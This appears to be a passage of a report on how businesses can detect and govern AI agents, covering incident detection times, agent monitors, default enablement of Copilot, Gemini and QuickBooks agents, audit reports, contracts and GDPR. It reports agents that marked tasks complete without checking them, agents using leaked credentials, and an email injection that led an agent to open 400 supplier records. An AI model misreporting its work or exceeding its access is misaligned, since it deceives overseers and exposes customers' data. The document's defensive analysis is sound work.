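The difficulty of detection applies better to business software. OpenAI had detailed transcripts, security specialists and control over the models, but it still took weeks to find one incident and missed the significance of early signs of another. Most vendors of business software will have less of all three. The agents at Hugging Face also used credentials that other people had accidentally published, so they looked like permitted users, as the invoice agent did when it used Keller's login.

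### Exposure in ordinary business products

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential, although those customers had set up data loss prevention policies, which are rules meant to keep labelled content away from certain uses, including Copilot. In a service notice quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft wrote that emails with a confidential label "are being incorrectly processed by Microsoft 365 Copilot chat". The fault affected emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders.

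Customers discovered on 21 January that Microsoft Copilot was summarising emails labelled confidential, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026). Microsoft began to deploy a fix in early February, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*, so Copilot went on processing these emails for at least 11 days after customers noticed. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* adds that Microsoft hadn't said how many customers the fault affected.

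Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot summarised emails for the users who had written them (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). If so, this was much less serious than a leak to an outsider, but it was still a data exposure in the sense used here, because the customer had decided that Copilot was not entitled to the emails. A law firm, for example, may have promised a client that no AI system would process the client's documents, and that promise would be broken even if only the client's own lawyer saw the summary.

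An auditor could have caught this fault, like the gap in Copilot's audit log the year before, only by testing the right case, which here was a labelled email in Drafts or Sent Items. To find out later which emails Copilot had summarised, a customer would have had to rely on that same audit log.

Coding agents can also expose data less visibly, by repeating secrets in their session transcripts. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examines 45 sessions that one author, an engineer at Intel, held with Copilot's coding agent between April and October. A search of the raw records found text resembling a password or access key in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. Many of these matches may be harmless, but 208 were almost certainly real access tokens, five of them distinct. The agent had repeated secrets in its messages and put them into commands. Anyone with access to the transcripts could have copied them,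 and the paper states that the affected credentials must be replaced.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to discovery | What an attestation report might have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, while reviewing old runs | 54 days | Poor monitoring of the portal, if an auditor had examined it |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, during the attack | Probably the same day | At OpenAI, that staff investigated alerts, but not that they misjudged one |
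| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic made the disclosure | At most 120 days for the earliest | Nothing, unless the system description included the test environment |
| Labelled emails in Copilot | Customers | Discovered on 21 January, with a fix from early February | An exception, if the auditor had tried the affected folders |
| Secrets in coding transcripts | The researchers | Up to about six months | Whether anyone searches stored transcripts for secrets |

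The organisation under attack made the only clearly quick discovery, while watching its own production servers. The invoice customer can set up similar monitoring that doesn't depend on the vendor noticing a problem first. Its bank can send an alert for every payment to a new account, and its file server can send one when the agent's account opens anything outside the invoice folder.

### Work that ends without a check

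Khan and K S also measured how often the coding agent handed work back without checking it. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human request to the next, and found 893 in which the agent edited code. They then used a set of rules to detect any independent check after the last edit, such as running the changed program, testing it or opening the changed web page.

After correction for the rules' errors, 23.4% of these episodes ended without a check (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The agent's task list was even less reliable, since 186 of the 322 tasks (57.8%) that it marked complete after editing files had no check between the last edit and the mark.

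The rules recorded only whether a check ran, so the share of episodes without a successful check could be higher. But the engineer may have tested some of the work by hand, which wouldn't appear in the agent's records. The figure is a reason to measure other agents, but it isn't an estimate for all of them because it comes from one person and one product.

An agent's statement that it has finished is poor evidence that it did the work. An invoice agent might mark an invoice "matched to purchase order" without having opened the order, and a monitor that reads only this status would report no problem. Even the requested action may not have happened. In the same sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded, so a monitor that recorded each request as a completed edit would have been wrong about those 40.

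A monitor can also miss unauthorised access if it keeps too little history. Of the 45 sessions, 19 lasted longer than a day, and one spanned about 43 days. Khan and K S calculate that a tool that reloads only two megabytes of each transcript after a restart would lose 48.1% of the material, which could include an improper query made early in a long task. OpenAI found the Medicare access in August only because it still had records from June.

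Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI reports that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor, which makes records of what an agent did more important.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

A monitor can miss an unpermitted action or raise an alarm about a permitted one. The *Soei* figures give a rough estimate of both error rates for the rules that detect unchecked work. The rules flagged 25.1% of episodes. Of 30 flagged episodes sampled, 25 were unchecked, and of 30 unflagged episodes sampled, 29 had a check. If these samples are representative, the rules flagged about 89% of the unchecked work and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the checked work. The samples are small, so the true rates could be quite different.

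Suppose the invoice vendor had a monitor for unpermitted tool calls with the same error rates. Let d be the share of unpermitted calls that it flags, f the share of permitted calls that it flags by mistake, and b the share of all calls that are unpermitted. The share of its alerts that are correct is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

In the coding sessions, 23.4% of the episodes were unchecked (b = 0.234), and about 83% of the flags were correct. If, as before, one in 10,000 of the invoice agent's calls is unpermitted, the formula predicts that only about 0.16% of alerts would be correct, or one in 620.

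False alarms would far outnumber real ones because nearly all calls are permitted. At 5,000 calls a day, the monitor would raise about 275 false alarms daily, while a real problem would occur only every other day. At two minutes per alert, someone would spend more than nine hours a day on false alarms and would probably give a real alert the same quick look as the others.

For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one permitted call in 11,000. Ordinary code can achieve that rate when the rule is exact, such as flagging payments to an account missing from the supplier records. The rate is hard to achieve with a model that judges whether a query seems related to an invoice.

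The vendor can increase the share of alerts that are correct by monitoring only risky calls. Suppose 50 calls a day are risky, such as those that involve changed bank details or files outside the invoice folder, and all the unpermitted calls are among them. The same monitor, applied only to these 50, would raise about three alerts a day, and about one in seven would be correct. A person could check all of them carefully. But the monitor would miss any unpermitted call that the vendor hadn't classed as risky.

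Counting alerts together also helps when failures come in clusters. In the earlier example, a manipulated email led the agent to open 400 supplier records. The vendor could divide the agent's calls into groups of ten and stop the agent once a group contains five alerts. With these error rates, the agent would probably have opened about six records before it stopped. During normal work, the rule would stop the agent by mistake about once in 10,000 groups, or roughly every 20 days.

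This calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. In practice, a monitor that wrongly flags one query in an unusual but legitimate task will probably flag the next one too, so there would be more false stops. Counting also doesn't help when a single call does the harm, so the vendor still needs the gate for payments.

### What would settle the question

Vendors could help most by publishing, for each incident, when the first unpermitted action happened, when the first alert went off, when someone understood what the alert meant, when the agent stopped, and when the people affected heard about the incident. A single detection time can mislead. At OpenAI, the alert of 27 June came 14 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so a company that counted only the first alert could claim to have detected the attack before it began.

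Such figures would still leave out the incidents that nobody discovers. Searches of old records can reveal some of them, as OpenAI's review did, so companies could publish how many runs they searched and how many incidents they found that live monitoring had missed. A vendor could also have outsiders make harmless but forbidden calls through the agent's account, at times the monitoring team doesn't know. If the team caught all 60 such calls in a year, the formula for clean samples would put the upper limit on its miss rate for calls of that kind at 4.9%. An auditor could choose the times and list the results in a SOC 2 report, and the customer would learn much more from them than from a finding that the alerting software was running.

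The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents and establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether an agent tried to deceive people. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but investigators could publish the basic facts sooner with a narrower one.

Companies now largely decide for themselves whether to disclose what their agents have done. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report such breaches. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. The time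 limit is still unclear. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have shortened the 30 days OpenAI took to notify Services Australia, but not the 54 days OpenAI took to notice it.

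## What default enablement does to a customer's assurance

A customer can follow up on an incident report, or do its own monitoring of an agent, only if it knows the agent is running. Under default enablement, a vendor switches an agent on for existing customers unless they opt out, so a customer may not know it is running. In that case, nobody at the customer has chosen the agent, named an owner for it or checked whether the vendor's SOC 2 report covers it.

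Yearly vendor reviews can easily miss such a change. In a webcast summarised by SC Media, host Joshua Marpet described a vendor that passes its annual assessment and adds AI months later in a routine update. The customer sees an upgrade to a product it has already approved, so it doesn't reassess the vendor. Marpet's guest sells software for assessing vendors, but the problem they describe arises simply because the update comes after the assessment.

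### Eleven months without a report

Suppose the customer was already using the finance software when the vendor added the invoice agent, and the vendor gets a Type 2 SOC 2 report each year.

| Date | Event | Auditor's evidence on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | The examination period ends | None |
| 15 August 2026 | The auditor issues the report | None, because the agent wasn't yet in use |
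| 15 September 2026 | The vendor switches the agent on | None |
| 30 June 2027 | The next period ends | None that the customer can read |
| 15 August 2027 | The auditor issues the next report | An opinion that includes the agent's first nine and a half months, if the system description covers it |

No auditor's report covers the agent for eleven months, during which it makes about 1.7 million tool calls. If the vendor leaves the agent out of the next system description, the customer waits until at least August 2028 for a report that covers it.

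The wait depends on when in the period the vendor switches the agent on. If it does so t months into a twelve-month period, and the auditor needs six weeks after the period to issue the report, the customer waits

13.5 − t months

For 15 September, t is 2.5 and the wait is eleven months. An agent switched on at the start of July would take more than thirteen months to appear in a report. One switched on at the end of June would appear after six weeks, but the auditor would have only about a day of its operation to examine. Six-month periods would shorten the wait for the first report on the invoice agent to five months, with the report arriving in mid-February 2027.

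Vendors often cover the time between reports with a bridge letter, a short statement from management on whether its controls have changed materially since the last report's period ended. The letter usually covers no more than about three months. The invoice vendor might send one for July to September.

The letter wouldn't give the customer assurance about the agent. It is the operator's own statement, and no auditor has examined it. It is also meant to extend the findings of the last report, which has none on the agent. Management could honestly write that no control had changed even though the vendor's software had begun to prepare payments, because the vendor still reviewed access every quarter and approved code changes as before.

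A customer can still make some use of the letter by asking management to list in it every agent it has switched on since 30 June, with the data each can read and change. Managers are more likely to be careful in a signed statement than in a sales call.

The vendor could pay for better evidence. An auditor could issue a Type 1 report on the design of the agent's controls before 15 September, or submit forbidden calls under agreed-upon procedures. CC8.1 already requires the vendor to test and approve the release, but the customer won't learn whether the vendor did so until August 2027. Records from a policy gate would be useful sooner, if the vendor shares them with the customer, because they begin with the agent's first call.

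### What changes on the day

Default enablement changes where the customer's data goes. Until 15 September, employees uploaded invoices to the finance software and the suppliers' emails stayed on the mail server. The agent now reads the mailbox, sends the text to a model and keeps notes from earlier tasks, so copies of a supplier's bank details may exist in three more places. If the customer has promised a business partner that their contract terms will stay within certain systems, enabling the agent may break that promise before any employee has used it.

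The model may also come from a company that the customer has never assessed. The August report can't list a supplier that the vendor added in September. In data protection contracts, a subprocessor is a company that handles the customer's data on the vendor's behalf. A new model host may appear on the vendor's list of subprocessors and still be missing from the next SOC 2 report, because the vendor decides separately whether the host is a subservice organisation.

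An agent can expose more data without any change to access rights. M. Keller, the accounts clerk, is allowed to open all 3,000 supplier records but opens perhaps 30 a day. An agent with the same rights could open all of them in 50 minutes at one per second. A quarterly access review would show the same rights as before, including any granted carelessly years ago that did no harm because Keller never used them.

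Finally, the agent needs customer-side controls that the customer hasn't set up. The August report lists the controls the vendor expected customers to operate when the software had no agent. A customer that operates all of them has still not chosen the agent's mailbox or decided which payments need a person's approval. Until then, the vendor's defaults apply. If the vendor set the approval limit at €10,000 and most of the customer's invoices are for about €2,000, hardly any payments will go to a person for approval.

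### Anthropic's models in Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft changed the suppliers behind its Copilot assistant through a default setting. According to *Coming Soon*, Microsoft's notice to administrators, customers could opt in to models from the AI developer Anthropic from September 2025, under Anthropic's own terms. On 8 December, Microsoft added a switch that was on by default for most commercial customers and took effect on 7 January 2026. Only global administrators, who hold Microsoft's most powerful administrative role, can change it, and switching it off can remove some features.

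The new arrangement made Anthropic a Microsoft subprocessor, so Microsoft's contract and data protection terms applied to Anthropic's models. This benefited customers, who no longer had to accept a second company's terms to use them.

Microsoft left Anthropic's models off by default in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom, and didn't offer them to government customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) suggests the likely reason was that Anthropic processes the data in the United States.

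The European exception narrowed four months later. Microsoft's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* describes a separate setting for customers in these regions, which turned on the models in Excel and PowerPoint from 4 May 2026, subject to Anthropic's capacity. The models process data outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. According to the notice, the new setting was on by default even for customers whose January setting was off. An administrator who had deliberately left Anthropic off in January therefore had to turn off the new setting as well.

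In Word, Microsoft kept the models off by default in the same regions, so a European company that never changed its settings could have Anthropic's models available for its spreadsheets but not for its Word documents.

It may be hard to tell later which model did what. Microsoft describes on-screen signs that show users when an Anthropic model is working, but its instructions for this setting don't mention a log of when one was used. Directions on Microsoft (2026) found that it isn't always clear which model some Copilot features use.

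### A paused installation and a new subscription

Another Microsoft default shows that customers can get little warning of a change even when it was first announced months earlier. Microsoft (2025) published a notice on 12 September 2025 about automatically installing the Copilot app on Windows devices that have its desktop office software, and has since revised the notice five times. In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) paused the installation but left the app on devices that already had it. On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that installation would resume in early June, and a later version of the notice dates the first stage to 4 June.

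Administrators could opt out, and Microsoft excluded the European Economic Area. According to its deployment guidance, it also excluded devices on its Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel. The app mainly gives people a new way to open Copilot, so installing it affects a customer's assurance much less than a new model supplier does. But an administrator who stopped following the matter in March might have had two days to react.

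Google made a broader change in January 2025, when it added its Gemini AI features, previously sold as add-ons, to all Workspace Business and Enterprise plans. *Google Workspace Plans See Price Hike as Gemini AI Expands* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Google announced the change on 15 January and raised prices to pay for it. Business customers started receiving Gemini that day and Enterprise customers on 29 January, according to Android Central's *Google drops a major Gemini update for Workspace Business and Enterprise users*.

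9to5Google reported that some administrators then looked for a way to switch the features off and found none. Only customers with Enterprise editions can manage Gemini within individual services such as Gmail. Other customers can switch off Workspace's "smart features" as a group. They can also block the separate Gemini app, but that doesn't affect the AI features elsewhere.

In one respect, Google prepared customers better than the invoice vendor does. When it announced the change, Google (2025) cited SOC 1, 2 and 3 reports and several ISO certifications. A vendor can have a product examined while selling it as an add-on, before giving it to every customer. If the SOC 2 report's system description included Gemini and its period reached back far enough, the customer had an auditor's opinion on the first day. The customer would have to read the report to confirm both conditions.

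### Agents that change records

In these cases, Copilot and Gemini mostly answer questions and draft text. The Microsoft 365 Admin agent, released in July 2026, can also manage a company's users, licences and groups. Microsoft pre-installed it worldwide for everyone with a built-in administrator role and announced on 22 July that it was already available (Microsoft, 2026).

Despite the lack of notice, the agent has sensible limits. An administrator must confirm every action that changes something, and the agent offers only actions that the administrator's role permits. An organisation can also block the agent or restrict who gets it. A similar confirmation rule would let the invoice agent look up a supplier by itself but require Keller's approval before it edited the supplier's bank details.

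Microsoft records the Admin agent's actions in the ordinary audit logs of the services it changes. The notice doesn't specify whether log entries name the agent. If they name only the administrator, an investigator will have difficulty telling the agent's actions from the administrator's, as with the agent that used Keller's login.

The Accounting Agent in QuickBooks Online, Intuit's bookkeeping software, comes closest to the invoice agent. According to Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features*, several subscriptions include it, and it automatically matches bank transactions to paychecks, payroll taxes and bills that customers paid through Intuit's services. Each matched transaction carries an "AUTO" badge. According to Insightful Accountant's *More About What's New in the New QBO Accounting Agent*, when Intuit introduced its agents in July 2025, existing subscribers in the United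 States could keep the old version until 1 August.

Intuit promised that the agent would never post anything without the user's knowledge. Intuit can keep that promise with a badge, but the user learns of the entry after the agent has made it. This is often good enough for a bookkeeping match, because someone can undo it, but a payment is harder to undo.

Customers have received different answers about switching the agent off. On Intuit's forum, in *how can I turn off all AI agents in processing transactions*, CherylJua complained that payments were posting automatically to the wrong customers when the amounts due were the same. An ordinary matching rule, rather than an agent, may have caused those entries. An Intuit employee answered that the option to turn off AI agents was unavailable. In *How do I turn off AI on my QuickBooks Online account*, someone else told kat97 how to leave the Accounting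 Agent by returning to the earlier banking page. These are single posts, and the answers may date from different versions of the product, but a customer looking for the switch would find both.

| Change | Time to react | Who could switch it off | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Copilot, January 2026 | 30 days after the switch appeared | Global administrators | Off in the EU, EFTA and UK; unavailable to government customers |
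| Copilot app, June 2026 | Nearly nine months from the first notice, but two days from the notice that ended the pause | Administrators | European Economic Area; one update channel |
| Gemini in Workspace, January 2025 | None for Business editions, two weeks for Enterprise | Service by service, only administrators of Enterprise editions | Education customers kept a separate add-on |
| Microsoft 365 Admin agent, July 2026 | None | Administrators | None announced |
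| QuickBooks Accounting Agent, July 2025 | One month for existing US subscribers | Intuit's forum has conflicting answers | None announced |

### The vendors' reasons

Vendors stress that their AI respects existing permissions. Microsoft makes this point about the Admin agent, and Google applies a customer's existing data protections to Gemini automatically. This is important because an agent that could open files its user can't would break the customer's access controls. But the permissions are only as good as the customer's past decisions, which were made with people in mind, as with Keller's right to open the payroll file. Vendors' protections can also fail, as when Copilot summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential.

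A second argument is that employees will use AI anyway, and that a tool under the company's contract is safer than one they find themselves. This is plausible, because if Keller pastes invoices into a personal chatbot account, her employer has no contract with its operator and probably no log. Microsoft provided an example of the benefit when it moved Anthropic's models from separate terms to its own contract.

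The argument is weaker for an agent that prepares payments. Keller's private chatbot can't reach the payment system, so the agent would add a new risk without necessarily replacing the old one. Employees could also stop using unapproved tools just as quickly if an administrator switched on the approved one after a review.

Vendors also point out that administrators keep control, which is often true, but not always through the setting an administrator would expect to use. Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025) announced that two Copilot agents would stay available to licensed users even where administrators had disabled Copilot agents. Microsoft published the notice on 12 November, and the change began on 15 December. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) planned to enable built-in agents by default for licensed users of Teams, its chat and meeting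 software. Administrators can control these agents, but separately from the organisation-wide settings for Microsoft's apps.

Someone at the customer has to keep track of each new setting. Microsoft tells customers that some AI subprocessors are on by default and that they should verify the settings, but a company without a full-time administrator is unlikely to do so every month.

Defaults also benefit vendors. Amplitude, which makes analytics software, set its agent's chat sidebar to open by default on large screens after an experiment in which 16.6% more users sent messages. According to Amplitude's *Global Agent chat sidebar opens by default on large screens*, the sidebar reopens if a user closes it and doesn't send three messages within seven days. The experiment's result is a reason to doubt that customers who leave a default unchanged have decided to accept it.

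Microsoft has shown that it can sell an agent without switching it on for everyone. Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across the company's office software, was off by default when Microsoft released it in June 2026. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026) reports that Microsoft bills for the agent separately, partly by tool calls and running time, and that administrators can set spending limits. Customers would have been angry about an unexpected bill, and unexpected access to their data deserves at least as much caution.

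### What customers can ask for

Customers can ask for notice before a vendor switches on an agent, but how much this protects them depends on how the contract defines notice. Microsoft's data protection terms of January 2020 let the company give notice through a website, and the notice counted from the day it became available there (Microsoft, 2020). Under a clause like that, the notice period can run out before anyone at the customer has read the notice.

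Contracts have also allowed less time for AI than for other changes. Microsoft used to promise at least six months' notice of any new subprocessor that would process customer data. In May 2026 it cut this to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). In return, customers can disable the new subprocessor until at least six months after the notice. PPC Land takes this to mean that the right to block the supplier then expires. The words "at least" allow Microsoft to offer that option for longer, but it hasn't promised to. Microsoft has since published a November 2026 edition of these terms, so customers should check the current wording.

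Thirty days is tight for a company that has to find out what data the new supplier will receive, assess the risk and get a decision from its lawyers, IT staff and data protection officer before it changes the setting. Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, a lawyer quoted by PPC Land, asks who in the company monitors these notices and whether the business can disable the function. Many companies may have nobody monitoring the notices.

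Under such contracts, the customer's last resort is often to terminate. Microsoft's customers can terminate the affected service without penalty before the notice period ends, but PPC Land points out that this could mean giving up email and everything else in the subscription. A version of Google's clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Opportunity to Object to Subprocessor Changes Clause in Contracts* also lets the customer object to a new subprocessor by terminating the agreement within 90 days of being notified. Few companies will replace their office software over one model supplier, so an off switch is more useful to them than a right to terminate.

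Some contracts limit changes to the terms but not to the product. Microsoft (2025) fixed its data protection terms for the length of a subscription, but an agent can start work mid-subscription without any change to those terms. In an agreement signed in 2023, Google (2023) gave 30 days' notice of most material changes to its online terms, but changes that applied to new functionality took effect immediately.

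An older edition of Microsoft's terms has a more useful clause. If new features brought materially worse data protection terms, Microsoft had to let customers choose whether to use them, without loss of existing functions. The invoice customer could ask for a similar right to refuse any agent the vendor adds and keep the finance software it already pays for, whether or not the terms get worse.

For the invoice agent, a reasonable contract could contain the following:

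- **Notice:** The vendor emails a named person 60 days in advance, with a list of the data, tools, suppliers and default settings involved. The customer can opt out before the agent starts.
- **Defaults:** Preparing payments, editing supplier records and sending emails stay off until the customer switches them on, as does access to any new data source.
- **Logs:** The customer can export the full action log from the first day, including refused calls, and the vendor keeps it for at least 14 months.
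- **Audit:** The vendor confirms in writing that the next SOC 2 examination will include the agent. Until then, the customer may have an outside auditor test the agent with the customer's own settings.

The right to opt out in advance matters because vendors don't always offer it. In *Stop switching AI features on without us asking* (2026), a customer of the support-software company Zendesk complained that they had to wait for unwanted AI features to start before they could switch them off. Another customer replied that opting out required a form.

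New data sources belong in the second item because an agent can cause harm even when it only reads data, as it did with the payroll file. The 14 months in the third item cover the 11 months until the next report, plus three for the customer to investigate any findings.

A small company can't negotiate this with Microsoft or Google. It has a better chance with a finance software vendor that has 500 customers, especially if several of them ask. It can also choose between large vendors partly by their defaults, which it can often learn from their notices before it buys.

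### What the GDPR adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives customers some rights that they don't have to negotiate. The customer is normally the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the vendor is its processor. Invoices often contain personal data, such as the names of suppliers' employees and the bank details of self-employed people.

Article 28(2) forbids a processor to engage another processor without the controller's prior written authorisation, which can be specific to one company or general. If it is general, as is common for business software, the processor must tell the controller about any intended addition or replacement and give it a chance to object. The article does not set a number of days for this.

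PPC Land reports that the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse concluded in November 2025 that companies could use Microsoft 365 in line with the GDPR, after negotiations over seven shortcomings. One was too little notice of new subprocessors, which Microsoft addressed with a detailed list and the six-month commitment. The shorter notice period for AI suppliers followed half a year later.

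However, the article covers companies, not what they do with the data. If the invoice vendor already uses the model's host for a search function, the host is an authorised subprocessor. The vendor could then build the agent on the same host and send it every supplier's emails without adding anyone to the list. The customer would need a contract term that covers new uses of an existing subprocessor.

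Article 25(2), on data protection by default, requires the controller to process by default only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to the amount of data, the extent of the processing, the storage period and who can access the data. An agent that reads a whole mailbox to find invoices would be hard to reconcile with this rule if it could work with a separate mailbox for invoices.

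The duty under Article 25 of the GDPR falls on the customer as controller, even though the vendor chose the default. A customer that leaves the agent's settings alone may be responsible for processing it never considered. The GDPR encourages software makers to design products that let controllers meet their obligations, but Article 25 doesn't bind those makers directly. It does give the customer a good argument for asking the vendor for narrower settings, and a legal reason to change the settings itself if the vendor refuses.

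Article 28(3) of the GDPR also requires the contract to let the controller, or an auditor it chooses, audit the processor. But the regulation protects only people's data, so if the agent prepares a payment to the wrong company, the customer has to rely on its contract.

### Evidence on how customers treat defaults

The dispute is partly about whether customers who leave an agent on have chosen to do so. Vendors could publish how many customers had an administrator open the relevant setting before the agent started, how many changed it, and how many did neither. The last group would include customers who read the notice and were happy with the change, so the vendor would also have to ask a random sample whether they knew about it.

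Comparing regions with different defaults could give a first estimate of how many customers keep whatever setting the vendor chose. Suppose 90% of customers leave an agent on where it is on by default, and 15% switch it on where it is off by default. If the two groups are otherwise alike, 15% want the agent enough to switch it on, 10% dislike it enough to switch it off, and the other 75% keep the default. Microsoft could calculate such figures for Anthropic's models, which started on in most countries and off in Europe, though European customers may have had their own reasons to leave them off.

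The invoice vendor would get a clearer answer from a staged rollout in which a randomly chosen half of its customers received the agent switched on and the rest had to switch it on themselves. After three months it could compare how many in each group had chosen a mailbox, set an approval limit and assigned someone to read the alerts. It could also count wrong payments and unnecessary queries per 10,000 invoices, and ask employees how often they still used unapproved AI tools.

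The vendors' case would be strong if customers who got the agent by default set up these controls as often as the others and had no more errors. It would be stronger still if those customers' employees also used fewer unapproved tools. If most of those customers never changed the approval limit, the vendor would know that its own setting determined which payments a person checked. It should then keep payments off until the customer sets a limit.
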